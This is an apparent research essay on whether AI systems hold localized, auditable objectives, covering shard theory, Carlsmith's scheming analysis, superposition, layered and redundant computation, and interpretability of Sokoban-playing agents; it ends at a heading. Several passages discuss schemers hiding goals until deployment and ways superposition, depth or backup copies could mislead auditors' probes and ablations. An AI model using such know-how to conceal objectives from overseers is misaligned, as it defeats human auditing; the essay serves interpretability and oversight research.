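Some critics of the worry about scheming AIs object to the idea of an inner goal. They define *goal realism* as the view that an AI's goal is a definite thing inside it that explains its behaviour. They defend *goal reductionism*, the view that an AI learns many heuristics that different contexts activate. Observers may still attribute a goal to the AI if that summarizes its behaviour compactly, but the goal then describes the behaviour rather than explaining it.

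Reductionists argue that representing goals separately from the rest of a network is inefficient, because engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from reusable modules. This is a reason to doubt that training will produce a separate module for goals. It is weaker evidence against a shared objective, because a network trained as a whole can still learn to represent a quantity along a single direction and use it in many contexts.

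Reductionists also argue that we would learn little from a goal even if we found one. They imagine a hospital's planning system in which a language model proposes $N$ plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If $N$ were enormous, they think the system would more likely find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, than cunning ways of avoiding lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. We might expect the cunning plans if we described the system's goal as avoiding lawsuits.

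The example is a convincing warning against putting a simple label on a classifier, but it doesn't show that the system has no objective. The system selects plans by an explicit score in a known place, and that score is high for some good plans and some absurd ones. An auditor who tested the classifier on unusual plans could discover that it gives endless cleaning a high score. She would also have to study the language model, because the classifier can choose only among the plans the language model gives it. So an objective may be localized even though the behaviour depends on much of the rest of the system.

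Reductionists also question how precise goals can be. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how natural selection could produce frogs that aim at flies rather than at little black dots in the sky, when both kinds of frog would eat equally well. He thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Reductionists answer that frogs have no such precise goals. Selection only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training likewise only has to produce networks that do so.

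An AI may meet situations that its training did not include. Two maze agents could behave identically in every maze with red doors and then go to different places when the doors are blue. If they have the same design, some difference in their weights must explain this, whether or not we call it a difference in goals. Reductionists grant that they can't yet predict which of a network's learned patterns will become more influential in unfamiliar situations. An auditor would want to know this, and she can investigate it without settling what a goal is by testing whether one state of the network affects its choices in many contexts.

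### Values that depend on context

Shard theory gives a more detailed account of how separate dispositions might arise. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that human values are "shards", or context-activated influences on decisions. For example, if a friend smiles at someone's joke, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and the person begins to form a disposition to seek the friend's company. A later post, *Shard theory*, asks whether the theory is true of humans and retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the juice pouch, then to move around to look for it, and then to think about where it might be.

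Several shards may favour different plans at once, and proponents describe the result as a kind of bidding. We can write a rough version of this as

$$U(a, c) = \sum_i g_i(c)\, v_i(a),$$

where $v_i(a)$ is how strongly shard $i$ favours action $a$, and $g_i(c)$ is how active that shard is in context $c$. Suppose a child can fetch some juice, which the juice shard rates at 5, or join a friend, which the friendship shard rates at 4. Each shard gives the other's action a zero. In the kitchen, the juice shard has an activity of 1 and the friendship shard 0.5, so juice wins by 5 to 2. In the playground, the activities are 0.3 and 1, and the friend wins by 4 to 1.5. The ratings never changed, but an observer who had seen only the kitchen would predict the wrong choice.

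In this formula, one shared objective is the special case where the $g_i$ are the same in every context. Real agents could fall anywhere between that case and switching completely from one shard to another. Proponents also suggest that shards can form coalitions and keep rival shards from becoming active, so an agent might start with many dispositions and end up with something closer to one objective.

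The theory is about humans, and the case for applying it to AI is fairly weak. *Shard theory* points out that AI systems often learn by reinforcement, as people do. But language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, and brains differ from transformers in many other ways. The theory at least shows that learning from reward need not produce a single representation, of reward or anything else, that the agent tries to maximize in every context.

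Further training may not remove the extra dispositions. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* considers a network that trains to collect gold coins and ends up with two motives, a desire for reward and a liking for gold things. If some episodes contain gold cupcakes, the liking for gold will sometimes reduce the network's reward, and training will probably weaken it. Without cupcakes, the two motives never conflict, so training lacks this reason to weaken either. Training might still favour one of them for being simpler, but Carlsmith considers mixtures fairly plausible. Training is therefore least likely to remove a disposition whose effects would show only after deployment.

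### Clean and messy pursuit of goals

Carlsmith distinguishes between clean and messy goal-directedness. A *clean* system consists of a "goal slot" and an engine that uses world knowledge and means-end reasoning to pursue whatever the slot contains. In a *messy* system, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, and goals are hard to separate from beliefs and abilities. Carlsmith says that the distinction is a matter of degree and not fully clear to him.

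Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere between having one shared objective and having many context-dependent dispositions. We may not want a cookie until we pass the jar. A bond trader may do better by following good instincts than by reasoning about every trade, although the same instincts would fail in a cryptocurrency market. But the trader can also reason through an unfamiliar problem to reach a chosen goal. Carlsmith expects AIs at or somewhat above human level to rely on local heuristics too, because any mind with limited resources can save effort by using them in environments it knows.

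Carlsmith points out that messiness doesn't guarantee safety, since people are messy and still seek power. A commenter in a related debate made a similar point using the example of a prison with five layers of security, each 90% reliable. If a prisoner makes no real effort to defeat the layers together, the probability that all five fail is only $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. A determined prisoner will try to make all five fail at once. An ordinary person with complicated motives may take longer to find a way than someone who cares only about escaping, but both are far more dangerous than a prisoner who makes no such effort.

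The human example shows that a messy system can pursue goals competently, but not that a trained network will. It does mean that we can't conclude a network is safe just because it has no single place where a goal is stored. It also suggests a difficulty for auditors, since a system could pursue a goal across many situations without having any single state they could read to identify it.

Messiness also affects what training and editing can do. In a clean system, a small change to the slot could redirect all its abilities, which is roughly what Wentworth's plan to overwrite the target of a search requires. In a messy system, a new goal might require changes to heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention throughout the network. Some researchers have also suggested that goals *crystallize*, meaning that once the slot contains a goal good enough for earning reward, further training will improve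 only the engine. Carlsmith replies in *The goal guarding hypothesis*, another part of his report, that this argument makes most sense if the slot and the engine are quite separable.

Abilities and values may also be hard to separate. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people applying for a job on a factory farm: one who loves the work, and an animal rights advocate who wants to donate the wages to animal welfare. The advocate will probably do the job less well because compassion interferes. Similarly, an AI that performs its tasks only as a means to some hidden end may not perform them as well as one that has come to like the tasks themselves.

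Carlsmith suggests, without pressing the point very far, that scheming may also require a cleaner system than ordinary good behaviour does. A helpful assistant can earn much of its reward through good local habits. A schemer has to be ready to drop those habits when they no longer serve its plans, so its good behaviour has to depend on reasoning about a later goal. If he is right, the objectives that would worry auditors most are also somewhat more likely to be explicit and shared across contexts than the dispositions of a harmless model.

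### Can a task be read from raw weights?

In Rajcic and Søgaard's 1,000-network experiment from *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, neither a linear classifier nor a more flexible one could identify from a network's raw weights which of two tasks it had learned. Each task was to separate two clouds of random points, whose centres and spreads differed between the tasks. A straight boundary could separate the clouds in either task, which guaranteed that training would succeed.

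They acknowledge that both classifiers may have been unsuited to the task, but they prefer the explanation that one goal can take many forms in the weights, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*.

A tiny network shows why raw weights can be so unhelpful. Suppose it multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $a$, then multiplies the result by a second weight $b$:

$$f(x) = b\,(a\,x).$$

The network's answer is the sign of $f(x)$. In one task, positive inputs should get positive answers, so the product $ab$ must be positive. The other task reverses the answers, so $ab$ must be negative. Networks that learn the first task from random starting points will have two positive weights about half the time and two negative weights otherwise. Those that learn the second will have one of each, in either order. The sign of $ab$ therefore always identifies the task, but $a$ and $b$ each average zero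 on both tasks, so a standard linear classifier learns to ignore them.

A flexible classifier could learn to multiply two numbers, but for a network with many hidden units it would have to discover many sums of products, and the units could appear in any order. A thousand examples may not be nearly enough for that. If Rajcic and Søgaard's networks had at least one hidden layer, this freedom in the weights could explain their result without any deeper fact about goals. If they had no hidden layer, the weights would describe the boundary much more directly and the classifier's failure would be harder to explain, though the two tasks' boundaries might have been so similar that there was little difference to find.

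Running a network is a simple way to recover its task from its weights. Given points from both tasks, the network should separate one pair of clouds well and the other badly, unless one boundary happens to work for both. The weights therefore contain the information, even if a classifier that reads them as a list of numbers cannot extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard did not probe activations, and a probe of one trained network's activations would not have to work across a thousand different arrangements of weights.

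The experiment also can't show whether objectives are shared across contexts, because each network had only one task. A better test would use a single agent that makes choices in many contexts. Researchers could find the internal state that sets the agent's target in one context, change the target from red things to blue ones, for example, and then make the same change to that state in the other contexts. An agent with one shared objective should head for blue things everywhere, while an agent with a separate target for each context should be redirected only in the first. Disabling the state would not be enough, since the agent might fail in other contexts merely because they share the machinery for search.

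## How superposition, depth and redundancy could spread an objective

An agent could be hard to audit even if a single objective guides it in every context. In principle, the direction that encodes the objective could overlap with thousands of others, many layers could each supply a small part of it, or spare copies could take over when a researcher removes one. Each of these would interfere with different tests.

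### Superposition

A layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If a network encodes more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a later layer that reads one feature also picks up a little of the others. In the earlier notation, where feature $i$ has direction $\phi_i$ and strength $\alpha_i$, reading it gives

$$\phi_i \cdot h = \alpha_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j\,(\phi_i \cdot \phi_j).$$

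The sum on the right is called *interference*. In $d$ dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions of unit length averages $1/d$, so with $d = 4{,}096$ a typical overlap is $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or $1/64$. Suppose 64 other features are active, each with strength 1. Their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so typical interference is

$$\sqrt{64} \times \frac{1}{64} = 0.125,$$

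which is small compared with a feature of strength 1. A cleverer arrangement of directions would hardly help. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, give a lower limit on total overlap. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the limit works out at a typical overlap of 0.0153, against 0.0156 for random directions.

Interference depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many exist. If all 100,000 were active together, the interference would be almost 5 and would obscure any single feature. Superposition therefore works only if features are *sparse*, meaning that few are active on any one input.

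The 0.125 figure also describes only the typical case. If all 64 contributions had the same sign, they would add up to about 1, as much as the feature itself. An attacker might construct such an input. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Elhage and colleagues that became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes to its input as superposition formed. A network that represented its rating of options in superposition might similarly rate an option highly even if it had nothing the objective favours.

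### Would a network share the direction of its objective?

In the smallest example, two on-off features share one dimension. The network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$, so a positive number means the first feature is on and a negative number means the second is. It makes a mistake only when both are on, because they cancel and look the same as if both were off. If each is on with probability $p$, independently of the other, the expected squared error is $2p^2$. A network that used the dimension for only one feature and always read the other as off would have an expected squared error of $p$. Sharing is better when $p < 1/2$, and at $p = 0.01$ its error is fifty times smaller.

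Shi and colleagues use this example to show how a probe can miss a feature. Reading positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of each feature's variance at $p = 0.01$, while a linear probe recovers only half of it, however rare the features are.

A network might use its objective on every token (a word or piece of a word). If the objective's signal never changed, it would need no dimension, because training could build the constant into the weights, but a rating has to change from one option to the next. In the example, a feature that is on half the time gains nothing from sharing a dimension, which suggests that a constantly varying rating would get a direction of its own.

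A model by Scherlis and colleagues, which the survey also reviews, supports this. It uses a feature's *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of its deviation from the mean divided by the squared variance, to measure how much of the feature's variation comes from rare, large values. Features can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Below 3, the more important features each get a full dimension and the rest get none. An on-off feature that is on 1% of the time has a kurtosis of about 98, so it can share dimensions. A rating equally likely to take any value in a range has a kurtosis of only 1.8, so it should get its own dimension if it matters enough to the network's performance.

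Interference is also a problem when a network compares options with similar ratings. Suppose two options differ in rating by 0.1, and each rating carries independent, roughly normal interference with a standard deviation of 0.125. The worse option would be rated higher about 29% of the time. Interference that affects both ratings equally would cancel, but otherwise training would favor strengthening the signal or moving it away from busy directions.

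These arguments come from small models that mostly just reconstruct their inputs, so they make a dedicated direction plausible but don't establish it. They also apply only to the rating itself. The facts behind it, such as whether something red is in view, may be rare enough to share dimensions. An objective that matters only when an unusual opportunity arises might also share dimensions, as might one of the context-dependent dispositions that shard theory describes. Superposition could most easily hide an objective that stays inactive until deployment.

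### Computing with shared neurons

A layer can store two features in superposition without computing anything from them. But if a maze agent values things that are both red and reachable, some part of its network has to combine the two properties. Hänni and colleagues designed a layer that does this for every pair of features at once, with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron counts how many of a random selection of on-off features are on, subtracts 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative, so it responds only when at least two of its features are on. The next layer checks for "red and reachable" by averaging the neurons that receive both features.

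A made-up example shows how much pairs of features can share neurons. Suppose there are 1,000 features, which form 499,500 pairs, and 4,096 neurons. Each neuron receives each feature with probability $1/16$. About 16 neurons then receive both "red" and "reachable", and each neuron receives both features of about 1,950 pairs. When "red" and "reachable" are both on, the average response of those 16 neurons is at least 1. When "red" is on with one unrelated feature, about one of the 16 responds by chance, and the average is about 0.06.

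Removing one of these neurons would erase about a sixteenth of the signal for "red and reachable", and the same share for many unrelated pairs. But as in the rotated network, the answer still lies along a single direction in the layer.

A layer can store far more features than it can compute in this way. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit about networks of fixed depth that must be able to carry out any task in a broad family of such pairings. The number of outputs these networks can compute grows no faster than roughly the square of the layer's width, whereas the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Hänni and colleagues also showed that some networks with random weights make every pair readable, so a probe for "red and reachable" could succeed in a network that has never used the combination.

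It is less clear whether training finds such arrangements. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons on 100 tasks. For each input $x_i$, it had to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network did better than one that used each neuron for a single task and left out the other 50. Bhagat and colleagues later traced this advantage to the random encoding of the inputs, which slightly mixed them together. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing, although they reported only single runs and did not fully explain the mechanism.

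Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the unmixed tasks. With the usual squared error, it learned only half the tasks. When they penalized large errors more heavily, the tasks shared neurons, with each task using 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons and each neuron contributing to 10 to 12 tasks. Training might therefore spread a rarely needed criterion over shared neurons or never produce it, depending on how heavily it penalizes occasional large errors.

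Even with superposition, an objective would lie in a low-dimensional subspace if the network read it along the same few directions in every context. To find those directions, researchers would need inputs in which the objective's signal varies independently of the other active features. Averaging over many such inputs would reduce the interference from those features. If the interference is typically 0.125 on one input, it falls to about 0.0125 in an average over 100 inputs with unrelated backgrounds. Averaging would not help if the same background features always accompanied the signal. For example, if every red object in the inputs were a door, averaging could not separate the signal for "red" from the signal for "door".

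### Depth

A network may also build up a rating over many layers. Suppose an agent compares two moves. Layer 5 scores how close each move brings it to something red, layer 12 adjusts for walls, and layer 20 subtracts points for danger. All three layers write along the same direction of the residual stream, which adds up their contributions:

| After layer | Added to move A | Added to move B | Total for A | Total for B |
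|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | −4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The agent chooses B, but a researcher who read the totals after layer 5 would have predicted A. Another who looked only at what layer 20 added would conclude that the agent avoids danger and miss its interest in red things. No single layer writes the full criterion, but the stream contains the complete rating after layer 20.

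Even if the layers write along three different directions, a later layer can still read the total along one combined direction, as in the earlier example of the door and the food.

A probe's result also depends on which layer it reads, though. Shi and colleagues note that whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. If layer 25 used the ratings to choose a move and layer 26 then erased them, a probe of the final layer would find the move but not the ratings. The survey also describes work by Lindsey and colleagues that found features present in most layers of a language model, with directions that drifted from layer to layer. Several layers may have built these features jointly, or an early layer may have built them and later ones amplified them. In either case, a probe trained on one layer could fail on another even though the information was still there.

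Braun and colleagues built a small network whose computations extend over two layers. They kept the 100 tasks but split the 50 neurons into two successive layers of 25. Each input entered a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions along its own fixed, random direction, and they read out the network's answer for that input along the same direction. To measure a neuron's contribution to a task, they multiplied how strongly it responded to the task's input by how strongly it affected the task's output. Neurons in both layers made large contributions to the same tasks, so examining either layer alone would have revealed only part of the computation.

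Braun and colleagues then applied attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into simple components and minimizes the number used on each input. A component could include weights from both layers. Most components corresponded to a single task, although more of them mixed two tasks than in the one-layer network. Braun and colleagues argue that a mechanism, such as a network's stored fact that the sky is blue, can be scattered over many neurons and layers and still be a single direction in the space of all the network's weights.

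The experiment shows that a computation can be spread over layers, but not how often this happens in ordinary networks. The design encouraged the network to use both layers by giving each so few neurons. The two-layer network also used the kind of random encoding that Bhagat and colleagues criticized, so it's doubtful evidence that networks can compute more functions than they have neurons. The most useful detail for an auditor may be that each finished answer is easy to read from the final stream, even though two layers worked on it. This is because the random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions.

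A process of elimination would be much harder to read. Suppose layer 5 rules out blocked moves, layer 12 rules out dangerous ones, and layer 20 picks the remaining move that goes nearest to something red. The agent puts safety before red things, but that priority exists only in the order of the layers and no state encodes it, like the preference for early queen moves in one of Cummins's chess programs. Probes might find which moves each layer rules out or picks without finding any common scale on which the agent weighs danger against redness.

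An objective assembled over many layers can be recovered from a low-dimensional subspace if its parts come together on a common scale before the network selects an output. Because attention can leave different parts at different positions in the text, they must also come together at one position and stay there long enough for a researcher to read them.

### Redundancy

Ablation can miss an important component if other parts of the network make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this *self-repair* in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played.

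A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*. McGrath and colleagues measured how much each layer's output directly added to the logit of the highest-scoring token. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on a different prompt and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. We would expect it to fall by at least that much, because the replacement should also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing information.

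Later layers were compensating. In one example, after the researchers disabled the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some late MLP blocks that normally push down the preferred answer also pushed less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Larger losses brought more compensation, and at layer 23 a straight-line relationship between the two explained 92% of the variation. The model repaired itself this way even though it had trained without *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which researchers had suspected was the cause of self-repair.

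Self-repair is less regular outside such prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several models as they processed ordinary text. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the 0.3 difference counts as self-repair. They found that many models, on average, partly compensated for the loss of a later head, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

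Part of this self-repair comes from *LayerNorm* and involves no backup. Before the model computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the division leaves everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

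Self-repair can also come from reduced opposition. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined three heads in the small language model GPT-2 Small that copy a person's name into the answer. When researchers removed all three, two later heads that normally counteract them accounted for 39% of the self-repair. These two heads contributed because they had less to counteract, not because they were spare copies of the removed heads.

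If the apparent repair comes from rescaling or reduced opposition, a researcher may have removed the learned objective and underestimated the effect of removing it, but if the repair comes from a spare copy, the network still has the objective.

Some repairs do seem to come from backup heads. In GPT-2 Small, backup heads start copying names once the usual heads are missing. They also copied names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the usual heads read, so both sets of heads apparently respond to the same cue. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the earliest capable head performs a task and marks it as done, so if that head is missing, the cue remains for a later one. This explanation may not hold for every task, because they noticed informally that the model did not seem to compensate for losing the heads that continue repeated sequences.

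None of these experiments removed an objective, so they don't show whether a network would have backups for one. McGrath and colleagues concluded that networks are more likely to withstand the ablation of more important components. They speculated that training may occasionally break parts of a network and so favour networks that still work when this happens. If so, an objective that the network constantly relied on might be one of its better protected parts.

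Even two copies are enough to mislead a researcher who removes one component at a time. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when copies A and B are intact and 0 when they are missing, and suppose that either is enough to make the agent head for red things. The behaviour is then

$$y = \max(a, b).$$

Removing A or B alone leaves $y = 1$, but removing both gives $y = 0$. The researcher would correctly find that neither component is necessary, but might wrongly conclude that neither has anything to do with red things.

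The obvious remedy is to remove components in pairs, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A transformer with 48 layers has 96 components if we count each layer's attention module and MLP block separately. They form

$$\binom{96}{2} = 4{,}560 \text{ pairs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{96}{3} = 142{,}880 \text{ triples}.$$

At one minute per test, testing the single components takes about an hour and a half, the pairs just over three days, and the triples more than three months. Testing smaller components would take far longer. If each layer had 32 attention heads, the heads alone would form 1,178,880 pairs. Removing half the network at once would cover many combinations, but it would probably ruin the agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to its objective.

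Restoring components can be much quicker than removing them. Researchers could start with a maze in which nothing red is visible, so neither copy is active, and copy in one component's activations from an otherwise identical maze that contains something red. If either copy is sufficient, restoring each one should make the agent head for where the red thing would be, and 96 tests would find both. Causal Tracing uses the same idea to locate facts. If the agent needs both components, restoring one has no effect, although removing one does, so a careful search would use both kinds of test.

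An objective can have redundant copies and still be low-dimensional. If every copy writes its rating along the same direction of the residual stream, researchers can remove all the ratings by deleting that direction after the last copy has written to it. If three copies write along three different directions, the ratings occupy at most three dimensions, but researchers must find all three directions to remove them. Deleting ratings may not change behaviour if the backup is a memorized habit rather than another rating. For example, an agent might have both a rating that favours red things and a habit of turning left, where the red things were in training. Deleting the rating would leave the habit, so the agent would still go to the same places in the training mazes.

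## What has been found in small planning agents

Researchers have looked most closely for plans and objectives in small networks that play games. The best-understood of these networks plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces how this network plans, mostly by reading its activations and weights directly.

In Sokoban, the agent moves up, down, left or right and pushes a box by walking into it. It can't pull boxes or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The training levels were 10 by 10 grids with walls around the edge, four boxes and four target squares. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing it off again, earned 10 for finishing the level and lost 0.1 for every step. An agent that finished in 30 steps without pushing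 any box off a target would score $4 + 10 - 3 = 11$.

The network has 1,285,125 parameters, about 1% as many as GPT-2 Small. It runs its three main layers three times before each move. Each layer has 32 *channels*, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. The network is recurrent and carries these grids over from one move to the next, so it can keep working on the same plan. It has no built-in planning algorithm or model of the rules.

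Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found that the same agent often walks in circles before it touches a box. When they made the agent wait six steps at the start of each level, about 75% of the early circling disappeared and its success rate rose by 4.7%. The circling apparently gives the network time to plan before it makes a move it can't undo.

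### How the network builds a plan

The network stores its plan as directions attached to squares. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two, a "box down" channel has high values at the first two squares of the route, and a "box right" channel has high values at the next two. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* calls these *path channels*.

The plan starts as short fragments. Some of the network's weights detect boxes, targets and the agent, and raise the path channels' values on nearby squares. Other weights then extend each fragment one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These weights form *kernels*, small grids that the network applies identically at every square. The kernels that extend a path in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight.

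Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The extension kernels spread these values too, so a negative value at a dead end travels back along the path and erases it. In one test level, a path growing back from the target went straight past a fork, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The negative value from the second wall weakened the path as far back as the fork. The other branch then grew from there and led to a solution. When the researchers forced the value at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Across cases from 512 levels, the same intervention prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and 48.9% for channels that hold imminent ones.

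If two directions compete at one square, their channels inhibit each other until only the stronger one is active. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes were active in the network at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

The network still has to turn the box's route into moves for the agent. Further channels copy the route, shifting it by one square to where the agent must stand to push the box. They also add a path from the agent to the box. Four channels pick out the next move at the agent's square, and four more copy that move across the grid for the final layers to read.

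The researchers also used this account to repair a failure. On long zig-zag levels, the plan faded before it was complete, and the network failed on every grid larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve these levels on grids up to 25 by 25. The researchers also found path channels and extension kernels in four other networks they trained separately.

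### How localized the plan is

The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and grouped them by what they seemed to encode:

| What the channels encode | Number of channels | Part of the stored plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Future movements of boxes | 20 | Yes |
| Future movements of the agent | 10 | Yes |
| Movements in several directions combined | 29 | Yes |
| The agent's next move | 8 | No |
| Locations of targets, and sometimes of boxes or the agent | 8 | No |
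| No clear meaning | 21 | No |

This grouping was tested by resetting channels before each move, which meant deleting what they had carried over and recomputing them from the current board. Resetting the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while resetting the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Resetting a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the smaller group, cut it by 41.3%.

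The 41.3% figure is also evidence about redundancy. If the path channels were spare copies of one another, the 22 that remained should have been enough. If each contributed separately and equally, we would expect a loss of about

$$\frac{37}{59} \times 57.6\% \approx 36\%,$$

which is much closer to the result. Several channels do encode the same direction, six of them for boxes moving down, but they have partly different jobs. Some hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead and others hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over. Having channels in several layers also lets a plan spread further before each move.

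The reset test measures only how much the network relies on memory. The eight next-move channels belong to the group whose reset did little harm, because the network can recompute them from the plan at every step. Yet they control the agent almost completely. When the researchers edited them to specify a different move, the agent made a different move about 99% of the time.

Taufeeque and colleagues compared edits to the path channels with edits along directions that earlier probes had found. Editing the box channels changed the agent's move as intended in 86.3% of cases, against 82.5% for the probe, a difference within the margin of error. For the channels that represent the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute this larger gap to the probes' reliance on merely correlated channels. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few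 active entries of a large learned dictionary. Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel, and the channels predicted the agent's next action slightly better.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reached similar conclusions about another Sokoban network of the same design, which they trained themselves. They used probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would enter it and which way a box would leave it. A probe that read only the activations at that square did almost as well as one that also read the eight squares around it, so each part of the plan is stored in the activations at its own square. But probes worked about equally well in all three layers, so the plan is spread across layers.

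A network's design may affect how its plan is distributed across layers. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without recurrence, which has to compute its plan from scratch before every move. A probe that read all its layers together predicted box movements with an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed and false predictions) of 84.5%, while the best single-layer probe reached only 63.9%. Different layers probably computed different parts of the plan, so reading just one would have recovered only some of it.

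### The plan and the objective

A plan is what the agent intends to do, while an objective determines which plan it prefers. Experiments that rewrite the plan help to separate the two. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activations so that the plan followed the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99% of cases when they redirected its own path, and in 56 to 81% when they redirected a box. In those cases it still put every box on a target, so the edits had changed its plan but not its objective. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped forcing a poor plan on their agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it, so something outside the edited plan must have favoured the better one.

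Part of that preference is explicit. Eight channels mark the locations of targets or other objects, and the values in the path channels act somewhat like ratings of possible moves. Targets raise the values of moves that lead to them, and obstacles lower the values of moves that lead to dead ends. The network usually selects the move with the higher value.

The preference for short routes is implicit. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so if the path values were estimates of reward, longer routes should have lower values. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that they don't. The network usually chooses short routes because it finishes them first. If a path grows by one square at each end per update, a route of 7 squares is complete after about 4 updates, while a route of 13 needs about 7. By then, the shorter route has usually suppressed the longer one.

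The researchers tested this explanation on a level with routes of those lengths. They started the network with all but the last two squares of each route already planned. Both routes then connected at the same time, and the network chose the longer, 13-square route because its path reached the target with a higher value. When the longer route had three squares left to plan and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter route. The network seems to choose whichever route connects first, although this test used only one hand-built level.

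The learned objective differs slightly from the training objective. On that level, pushing the box along the longer route loses at least 0.6 more points. On ordinary levels the two objectives nearly always favour the same route, so an auditor who watched the agent play would have little reason to suspect a difference. She also could not read the preference for short routes from any state of the network.

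A probe could even mislead an auditor into thinking she had found the criterion by which the network chooses its moves. Besides choosing moves, the network estimates its future reward, and the training algorithm uses this estimate. Taufeeque and colleagues could explain at least 97.7% of the estimate's variance from the activations of any layer. But their probe probably just measured the number of squares the agent planned to step on, since it was nearly as accurate when it could read only averages over the whole board. Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for separate values for competing plans and found none.

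Even the explicit part of the objective is ambiguous in the same way as in the mazes with red doors. Each target is a red pixel in the image of the board that the network receives, so "push boxes onto targets" and "push boxes onto red pixels" describe the same behavior on every training level.

### Whether the network searches

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* claims that the network is conclusive evidence that agentic inner optimizers exist. The slides for a talk on the work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, make the same claim a little more cautiously, saying the network has "sort of a value function".

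In the 2024 study, an overlapping team, Taufeeque and colleagues, had instead concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They had seen the network revise plans, but had found neither several plans represented at once nor any mechanism that compared them. They also found that the thinking time the network needed on a level was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to consider. They acknowledged that the network might be searching with a different heuristic.

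The later work removes one of these reasons for doubt. In the level with two equally good routes, the network holds both at once, and cutting the connections showed what normally eliminates one of them. Obstacles also change the values of paths that run into them, which is at least a crude way of evaluating a plan by its outcome. Bush and colleagues give examples in which their agent appears to form an obvious route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. They compare its method to a search that runs forwards and backwards in parallel, but their evidence that it evaluates plans is qualitative.

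The network still compares options much more locally than the 2024 definition suggests. Directions compete square by square, and the network doesn't seem to score complete plans and pick the highest. The result can depend on which path connects first, which one is straighter, or a built-in bias, such as one towards moving down over moving right. The claim that the network is an inner optimizer is fairly convincing if its objective is to find a clear route from a box to a target, but less convincing if its objective is to solve the whole level. The researchers can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, and small changes to the board sometimes alter its plan for no apparent reason. Whether local competition counts as search depends on the definition of an optimizer, which researchers dispute.

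### A maze network with eleven cheese channels

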